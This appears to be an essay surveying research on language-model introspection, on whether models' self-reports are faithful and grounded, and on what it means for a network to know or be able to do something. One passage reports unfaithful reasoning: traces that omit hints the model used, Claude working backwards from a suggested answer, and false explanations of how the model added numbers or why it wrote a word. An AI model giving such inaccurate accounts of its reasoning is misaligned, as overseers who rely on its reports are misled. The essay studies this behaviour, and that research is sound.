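A model that has learned to do something may be unable to describe accurately how it does it, even if descriptions can change what it does. Chat models explain themselves fluently when asked, but their explanations may be wrong, so researchers need another way to find out what happened inside the network.

### Adding one way and explaining another

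*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. To check the role of the table, the researchers took a text in which the model used the same entry to complete the year 1995. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998.

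When asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the tracing showed the two parallel paths. The model's answer is partly right, since 6 + 9 = 15 does settle the last digit. The tracing captures only part of the computation, so it cannot completely rule out that the model also did some carrying.

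A language model asked how it added two numbers is likely to describe carrying the one, because its training text contains many human explanations of that method and predicting them lowers its loss. Where the text contains only a sum and its result, any internal method that makes the right digits likely will lower the loss, and no text describes the method the network ends up with. The model therefore learns to add from some examples and to explain addition from others, and nothing in ordinary training checks whether the explanation matches the method. Information about the method may still be available to the model, because attention can draw on activations from the positions where it worked out the sum. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain themselves by what seems plausible.

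Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer, but they can also leave out what decided it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that reasoning traces mention a planted hint in only a minority of cases. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic also traced Claude working backwards from a suggested answer to a hard problem, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

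### What a good report needs

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require a model's report about itself to be both faithful and grounded. A faithful report matches how the model behaves, and a grounded report is caused by the process it describes. Claude's account of how it adds is neither faithful nor grounded. A report can be faithful without being grounded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings.

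Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. They show why this matters by re-examining a 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. A model read sentences about everyday actions, each with a label that the researchers had computed from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. It did well, but it could have done so without reading its activations, because the labels largely followed whether the action was wrong, as in "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". When Singh and colleagues used the activations to compute new labels that did not follow the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

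To count as introspection, a model's report about itself should not rely on reading its own earlier output. Suppose someone asks a model whether its program picks words nearly at random or sticks to the most likely ones. The model could judge from how erratic its last paragraph was, but anyone else could do the same. Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 that introspection requires a model to be more reliable about itself than an outsider who uses no more computation.

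On the most demanding view, a report must also come from a representation of the model's own state *as* a state. Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that word has become likely. The answer is accurate and caused by the right state, but the network may not have represented that state before producing the word. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold. The program could be perfectly reliable without monitoring its states in the relevant sense, so accuracy cannot show that a report meets this requirement. Some theories of human self-knowledge do not include the requirement, such as those on which Anna finds out what she believes about the rain by looking at the clouds.

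### Reporting preferences learned from examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, with no text describing the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models said they were risk-seeking. They could not have copied this description from the fine-tuning examples, but training may have made boldness more likely in both their choices and their words. The same year, Atticus Wang and colleagues found that some fine-tuning of this kind works much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations. If so, one change produces both the behaviour and the description. That would count as grounding, even if the model never examined its own choices.

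Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test, in which the models had to report how much each of several features mattered. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features. Each decision-maker chooses the option with the higher score:

score = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>

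Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of a feature and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the option's value for that feature, put on a common scale. Suppose there are only two features, and Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and size a weight of −50. A small, dim flat with values of 0.25 for light and 0.2 for size scores 20 − 10 = 10. A large, bright flat with values of 0.75 and 0.9 scores 60 − 45 = 15, so he chooses it even though he prefers smaller flats.

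The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, never showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was now using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers were almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The people who chose between homes in Morris and colleagues' study did better, but they were reporting their own preferences and had just made the choices.

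Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about choices the models had not been fine-tuned to make. This suggests that the earlier reports were inaccurate partly because the models were poor at describing preferences they could already use.

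Singh and colleagues point out that these reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of live monitoring. The models never made a choice in the conversation where they reported the weights, so there was no decision to observe. They also answered in the role of someone else, and a model that learns from 50 choices that Macbeth likes bright flats may report this as it would any other fact about a character. In that case, it has turned examples of what to do into a fact it can state, but the fact is as much about Macbeth as about the model.

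### When reports catch up with choices

Training could also have produced two separate records that happen to agree, one guiding the model's choices and the other its reports about its preference. Atkinson and colleagues investigated this by repeating the experiment on open models, whose weights they could inspect and change. They left the original weights alone and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to every layer. They trained these only on choices, never on reports.

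A model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers learned to choose before it learned to report on its choices. At checkpoint 1,000, early in training, the preference weights estimated from its choices correlated at 0.82 with those the researchers had set, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the final reports even tended to contradict the choices, and nobody has explained why.

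To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapters layer by layer. In the later version of the model, both choices and reports responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than in the early version. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers. A network runs its layers in order, so a mechanism that puts preferences into words can only use information that is available by the time it runs. A preference that enters later may still affect the choice between two flats but come too late to affect the report.

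Atkinson and colleagues tested this explanation on a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers. Its reports were poor when they trained adapters on every layer, but much more faithful when they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20, so that the preferences had to be stored early. This is their strongest evidence, because they changed where the preferences were stored and the reports changed with it. They still don't know why ordinary training eventually moves the preferences forward in the larger model.

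They also compared which weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters, one in each pair on top of the early, unfaithful version of the model and the other on top of the late, faithful one. On a measure where 1 means that the two tasks depend on the weights in the same pattern, the faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. For reports, the adapters mattered most at layer 38 in both kinds of model. For choices, they mattered most at layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

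That measure only estimates causal effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched off all of an adapter's weights except those most important for one task, then tested the model on the other task. An unfaithful model needed 8 to 12 times as many groups of weights as a faithful one to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

Together, these results are good evidence that the faithful reports were also at least partly grounded. But the score cannot yet reliably identify unfaithful reports, because the two groups overlapped. A model with a low score and accurate reports may just be making up the right answer. The 32-billion-weight model reported fairly well throughout training if it could reason in writing first. Perhaps it tried out some choices and inferred its preferences from them, as an outsider would.

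### Familiar names and grammatical sentences

Models also report on what they know, for instance when they decline to answer a question. Anthropic found that, by default, Claude said it had too little information. If a question mentioned someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activity associated with known names suppressed that default and Claude answered. When the researchers artificially turned on this activity for Michael Batkin, a name Claude did not recognise, Claude claimed that he plays chess.

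A model's report "I don't know who that is" is grounded in how familiar the name is, not in whether the model has stored the fact in question. The two usually go together, but when a name is familiar and the model has no other information about the person, it may invent an answer. People make similar mistakes when a question feels familiar and they wrongly expect to remember the answer.

Privileged access is harder to show for grammar. In another 2025 study, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' answers to questions about the grammar of sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model might give "The keys to the cabinet are" a higher probability than the same words with "is", and also answer that the first is correct. But it could have learned that answer from grammar books. If its answers came from its own grammar, they should fit its own probabilities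 better than they fit another model's. The study found that similarity between the models largely explained any such advantage.

In a 2024 experiment, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to new questions. Each model did this better than other models trained on the same examples of its behaviour, which suggests that models have privileged access to themselves. But a model could succeed by computing the answer it would give and then describing it, much as someone can predict her café order by imagining the menu, without learning why she would choose it.

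### Concepts injected into the activations

All of these experiments concern lasting tendencies, preferences or knowledge. Live monitoring would require a model to report on the activations it is computing at the moment. To test for that, Lindsey changed the activations and asked whether the model could tell. He recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and so obtained a list of numbers *v* that stands for something like shouting. He then added this list to the activations *h* in one layer while the model handled a different text:

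*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The strength of the injection is set by *α*. The researchers told the model in the prompt that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. After the capitals injection, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the change. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Some other models did so less often. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

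Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have made up other details, such as their description of the thought as "overly intense". Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models he tested and generally did best, so newer models may do better.

In another experiment, the researchers put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model answered that it was an accident. But when the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, it answered that the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as a grounded report should. But its claim that it had intended the word was false, since it had not chosen the word, and the claim resembles the explanations people gave for choosing photographs they had never picked.

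A successful report has two parts, detecting an injection and naming the concept, and they are open to different objections. Naming might only work as in the "love" case, since injecting a concept makes related words more likely. Detection is harder to explain this way, because the capitals have no obvious connection with the word "yes". But Ely Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that injections can push a model towards answering "yes" in general. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued that detection does not depend on the content of the injection, because models could detect that something had happened without reliably identifying what it was. Detection can still be informative, just as a driver who hears an odd noise knows something about the car even if she cannot say which part is failing.

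*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, used the same kind of prompt and proposes a mechanism for detection. Activity in earlier layers carries evidence of a disturbance and suppresses later activity that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This looks much like the way a familiar name suppresses Claude's default refusal. This account also explains why a model can reliably answer "no" when nothing has been injected and still miss many injections, since a weak disturbance may not overcome the default.

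### Altered or merely unusual

In Lindsey's experiments, the model's activations were unusual whenever someone had altered them and normal otherwise, so a model that could only detect that something was unusual would have done just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X." They tested open models because they had no access to Claude's internals.

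When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections well above chance and rarely reported one on normal trials. But they often called manipulated prompts injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. Llama leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

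This undermines the claim that these models recognise interventions on their activations as interventions. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general. A person who notices that she keeps thinking about bread is aware of her own thoughts, even if she can't say whether she read about it or someone hypnotised her. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor what its states represent without knowing where they came from, and conclude only that the earlier results do not establish such monitoring.

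Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tried to answer the objection with a more precise task. A model read ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none", so a general tendency to answer "yes" would not help. The injection did not change the text, and only the first token of the answer counted. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

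The researchers found that two groups of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, have largely different functions. One group, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports any change. The other, one or two router heads in a later layer, helps select the position it reports. In one test, the researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word that matched the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the word that matched the gate heads in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads supplied a position.

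Zou and colleagues argue that the report is therefore more than a direct translation of the disturbance into words, and that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. Their circuit rules out the simplest version of the "love" explanation. But one would also expect Singh and colleagues' threshold program to have a gate that opens when some signal is strong enough, so the circuit doesn't settle whether the model represents its state as a state.

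They also tested whether any sufficiently large disturbance would have the same effect. Random changes of the same size led to correct answers in under 7% of trials in every model, and the models reported them no more often than they reported changes that had not happened. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials and had chosen the layer and strength to suit concepts, but did not select among the random changes.

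Another experiment suggests that random changes to a model's activations can be easy for it to locate. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a model with 32 billion weights for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time. Half of the changes were random and half were injected concepts, so even if the model located every concept, it must have located at least 79% of the random changes. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the model could not answer "none" and the injection covered a whole sentence. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that models in general respond only to meaningful concepts.

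### Information that does not reach the answer

Rubin and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much such a success proves. At several stages of the model's training, they trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early on, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%, compared with about 11% for guessing. The architecture alone therefore makes the change partly detectable, and the model gradually learns to use this information in its answers. A model that can report something so easy to detect in its activations may have no access to subtler facts about itself, such as how it adds numbers.

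Other models never learn to report such traces. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' responses to real changes ranked above their responses to sham ones 50.07% of the time, where chance is 50%. In two of the models, a classifier detected the changes from the same activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same answer but reported less confidence in it after a real change, and this difference in confidence separated real from sham changes 64.7% of the time.

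*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected state meant to represent pain. The state changed the model's behavior, and researchers could detect it where the model formed its answer, but the model reported it barely more often than in matched control trials.

These results may conflict with the more positive ones partly because the researchers made different changes to the models' activations. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the injection at a slightly later layer. One failed test therefore doesn't show that a model cannot report on its activations, and tests on models of this size provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

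Training can teach a model to make a particular kind of report about its own workings. After fine-tuning, one of Ferrara's models correctly classified all 200 test trials, which included changes that were not used in training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes training models to report states that arise in normal use. Some models have layers with many alternative parts, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert a certain layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a guess would almost never be right, and an ordinary reader could not work out the answer from the text. The models learned to answer questions of this kind without losing other abilities.

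Singh and colleagues would reply that such training may build a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability to introspect. That may not matter to someone who wants true reports. A more practical difficulty is that training needs correct answers, and some take a long time to find. A computer can automatically record which expert a layer used, but when Anthropic traced Claude's calculations in 2025, people needed a few hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of only tens of words.

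## What it means to say that a network knows

When a language model completes "Turin is a city in northern" with "Italy", engineers readily say that it knows where Turin is. Some philosophers think this can be literally true, some think it is true only in a new sense of "know", and others think it is false. They largely agree about what such models do, so better test scores alone won't settle the disagreement.

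People disagree about whether a network knows something partly because they define knowledge differently. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five definitions from epistemology and finds that they can give different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model answers that the platypus is a mammal, however the question is worded, but also answers that it does not feed its young on milk, even though all mammals do. If knowledge is true belief, and believing something means reliably affirming it, the model knows that the platypus is a mammal. If belief also requires accepting obvious consequences, it does not. If knowledge requires justification, the verdict depends on whether training on text by people who knew the facts gives a model good grounds, even though it usually cannot tell which text it learned something from. If knowing something means that others can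 rely on you about it, a museum clerk labelling a stuffed platypus might say that the model knows, but a keeper raising a young one would not.

### Tacit knowledge in a network

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what would have to happen inside a model for its knowledge to explain its behaviour. She adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, as when a program looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database, and with mere conformity to a rule. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about the shape of the pupils, but its correct answers do not show whether it uses either rule.

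In Davies's sense, a system tacitly knows a rule if it does not store the rule as a statement but has an internal structure that matches the rule and produces the behaviour. This differs from the usual sense of "tacit", since a system that meets Davies's conditions might also be able to state the rule. Budding explains the conditions with an imaginary network that reads sentences about tourist attractions and answers "Paris" or "Berlin":

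1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must represent something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Where several answers follow one pattern of meaning, a common mechanism must produce them all. A single mechanism would handle every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, for example. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if it always answered correctly.
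3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that fit the pattern must share a physical property that sets the mechanism going, such as a unit that is active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

In 1970, W. V. Quine objected to Noam Chomsky's view that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so it was unclear how anyone could tell which set guides a speaker who can't state any of them. Requiring a common mechanism answers this objection, because an experimenter can find out by interfering with the mechanism. If one structure produces every answer about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change all those answers, whereas changing one memorised sentence should affect only that sentence.

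Davies thought that networks which represent each word by a pattern across many units could not meet the third condition. The pattern depends on context, so "coffee" has different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and nothing ensures that both trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She thinks it is enough for similar inputs to have similar embeddings, since that guides them towards similar processing.

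The coffee example is less of a problem for transformers than this exchange suggests. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a transformer starts with a generic embedding for each token and adjusts it to the context in later layers. Both phrases therefore start with the same numbers for "coffee". It is harder to see what "the Eiffel Tower" shares with "the iron landmark built for the 1889 World's Fair". Even if later layers bring the two close together, a network could still have memorised separate answers for them.

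Budding's case therefore rests on experiments that change networks. Meng and colleagues edited facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and the edits usually carried over to reworded questions and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence of a common mechanism. Hase and colleagues found that edits also work in layers where tracing had found little, which suggests that the tracing may have missed the mechanism or found only part of it.

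One objection is that such a structure isn't knowledge at all, and better experiments would not answer it. People can use a belief for many purposes, but they use a tacitly known rule of grammar only to form and understand sentences. Budding knows of this objection and sets it aside. The objection seems especially strong for the models that could name a composer's work but could not name the composer when given the work. Davies's account requires a common mechanism only for a particular pattern of inputs and outputs, so it could count such a model as knowing the fact in one direction.

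The account also does not distinguish facts from skills. A mechanism that handles every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 could meet the conditions as well as one that handles every question about the Eiffel Tower. In either case, meeting them would show that the network had done more than memorise examples.

### A separate kind of knowledge, or none

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They distinguish it from "worldly" knowledge, the ordinary kind that people have, and ask how the two are related. Two models might both give good directions around Turin, one because it has learned which turnings usually follow which street names in text, and the other because it has built something like a map. Both have the ability, but the second is closer to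 having worldly knowledge and could probably still find a route if a street were closed.

Yildirim and Paul's account of instrumental knowledge resembles practicalism, except that practicalists think all knowledge of facts is a kind of ability, while Yildirim and Paul introduce a separate category for models. One objection is that if having instrumental knowledge just means having certain abilities, it cannot explain why a model has them. Davies's account does better here because it requires a structure that produces the behaviour. Yildirim and Paul can reply that they also go beyond abilities, since they take a model's appropriate answers as evidence that it has inferred the structure of its task, which may reflect how things in the world work.

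In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply that language models have no knowledge of any kind. They object that Yildirim and Paul treat these systems as agents rather than as models, and they dispute the pair's claims about causal understanding. In their view, only living agents know things. A map of Turin, for example, can help a visitor find the station without knowing the way.

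The comparison with a map is less convincing for a system that can answer new questions and correct its own working. Goddu and colleagues could say that such a system is a better tool but still not a living agent. They would then need to explain why only living things can know. One possible reason is that living things have something at stake, since an animal that is wrong about where to find food goes hungry. That may be why animals evolved the capacity to know things, but it is not obvious why anyone would need a stake to know that Turin is in Italy. Even if "know" is the wrong word for models, researchers still need a way to distinguish a model that can multiply unfamiliar numbers from one that can only recite a multiplication table.

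Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a more common argument, that language models cannot know or reason because all they do is predict the next token. Predicting the next token is the goal of a model's initial training, but it does not fully describe what the trained model does, and later training has other goals. For example, a model might predict the next token after "347 × 26 =" by recalling the answer, guessing it or calculating it.

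### What a model can do if it tries

Many researchers avoid the word "knowledge" and talk about capabilities instead. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average score stays well above a baseline *τ*:

E<sub>q∼Q, p∼P</sub>[*m*(*q*, *p*)] ≥ *τ*

Here *q* is a question from a range *Q*, *p* is a prompt from a range *P*, and *m* is the score for the answer. Small changes in wording must not make much difference. A model that always multiplies correctly when told to work step by step, but never with four other prompts, averages only 20% over the five. *The Master Key Hypothesis* allows for such cases by calling a capability latent if prompting or a change to the activations can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

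*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers each problem separately and counts it as within a model's reach only if the model's probability of solving it is above a threshold. This rules out lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will get it right at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, but its individual answers are unreliable.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. By this standard, a model that has to work step by step to multiply can still multiply. Their account adapts an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried.

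The reference to trying is meant to exclude coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but only because it followed the instruction. For Harding and Sharadin, a model tries to add if adding best explains its output. They do not assume that models have intentions. They propose testing whether a model is adding by changing the question. If it is, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer to 58, while replacing "+" with "plus" should make no difference. The model following the instruction will fail the first test because it will still answer 57.

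It is harder to say when a wrong answer counts as an attempt. Suppose a model leaves out every carry, so that it gives 242 for 47 × 6 instead of 282. "Multiplying without carrying" explains its wrong answers better than "multiplying" does. If those answers don't count as attempts to multiply, researchers will set them aside and be left with problems such as 21 × 4, which need no carrying and the model always gets right. They could then conclude that it can multiply. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of problems. Heeding that warning would prevent this mistake, but researchers must already have some idea of what multiplying involves to decide which range is wide enough.

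Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other difficulties. In translation, almost any change to a sentence matters, so there may be few irrelevant changes to test. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that it can't write hate speech. They are unsure whether the claim that it would succeed if it tried is either true or false.

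### Intention, drill and training

A model could have a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense and still lack know-how, much as Susie can reliably annoy Joe without knowing how to. If know-how is the ability to do something *intentionally*, and acting intentionally requires wanting something and planning how to get it, then the minimal kind of trying that Harding and Sharadin describe does not show that any network has know-how.

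However, Susie lacks control, not intention, and researchers can test a model for control without deciding whether it has intentions. They could insert a mistake into its working and see whether the model corrects it, or forbid one of its usual steps and see whether it finds another way to the right answer. A model that passed such tests would differ from Susie in the way that seems to matter. Someone could still insist that know-how requires wants, but they would need an argument other than Susie's case.

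The training method might also matter, since Ryle thought drill could produce only habits. Training on text looks much like drill, because the network does not judge its own predictions. But the outcome can be more flexible than a habit. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still produced the right verb forms when many words separated subject and verb.

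Some later training is more like what Ryle meant by training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes its own attempts at problems, and a program rewards correct answers. If checking its work leads to more correct answers, the model may learn to check. But the program determines what counts as success, while Ryle expected pupils to become judges of their own work. And unlike Ryle's mountaineer, who keeps learning while walking, a finished model carries a lesson from one conversation into the next only if someone puts it in the context or trains the model further.

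### Does a model know long multiplication?

Suppose someone asks a model for 347 × 26 and it answers 9,022. A person using long multiplication would work out 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then add the two. Saying that the model knows long multiplication could mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It can state the method | Ask in different ways, including about awkward cases such as a zero in the middle of a number | Whether it can carry out the steps |
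| It gets answers right | Set many new problems, varying their length and wording | How it gets the answers |
| It has an ability it usually doesn't use | Try better prompts, or fine-tune it briefly | Whether fine-tuning taught it the ability |
| It uses long multiplication internally | Find the partial products in its activations, change them and see whether the answer changes to match | Whether it can report its method |
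| It can say which method it uses | Compare the reports of models that use different methods internally | Whether it can report on other processes |

A model can learn from textbooks to state the method for multiplication without being able to apply it, just as GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to write in it. Conversely, a small network trained only on problems and their answers might multiply well but be unable to describe any method, because its training data contained no sentences.

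One answer is also weak evidence about whether a model can multiply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model may fail a single question because of ambiguous wording, random variation or an error in reading its answer. For instance, a grading program might reject "9,022" because of the comma. The paper therefore recommends looking for a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, such as all problems in which one number contains a zero.

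Correct answers can mislead too. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have memorised every product. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, far too many for a model to plausibly have memorised their products. Success on a random sample of those would show that the model calculates, but not that it uses long multiplication. It could also find 347 × 26, for example, by taking a quarter of 34,700 (8,675) and adding 347.

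A low score does not prove that the ability is absent. If a multiplication problem takes 15 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reach the correct answer only about 21% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 86%. A better prompt may produce such an improvement without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, it strictly speaking creates a different model. They think success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Researchers could check this by giving the same examples to a similar network that had never seen arithmetic. If it learned just as quickly, the examples probably taught both networks to multiply.

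A model's written steps do not show for certain which method it uses. Suppose it writes the intermediate results 2,082 and 6,940, then gives their sum, 9,022, as its answer. A researcher could change the first number to 2,092 and let the model continue from there. If the model relies on the written numbers, it should answer 9,032. If it still answers 9,022, it may have ignored the changed number or corrected it.

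When the model answers without writing any steps, researchers have to examine its activations. They might train a classifier that can find 2,082 there, but Millière and Buckner caution that this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. For grammar, researchers have also erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, which made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The equivalent test for multiplication would replace the activations for 2,082 with those for 2,092. If the model then answered 9,032, that would be good evidence that it uses this partial product, though it would not show how the model calculated it.

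Even a model that uses long multiplication might describe that method only because people usually do. Claude's explanation of an addition included carrying the 1, although it had apparently added in another way. To test whether such descriptions depend on the method used, researchers could train one copy of a model on worked examples of long multiplication and another on examples of a different method, without naming or describing either method. They would then need to change the activations to confirm that the copies multiplied differently. If both copies still described long multiplication, the first copy's description would be correct, but not because of how it multiplies.
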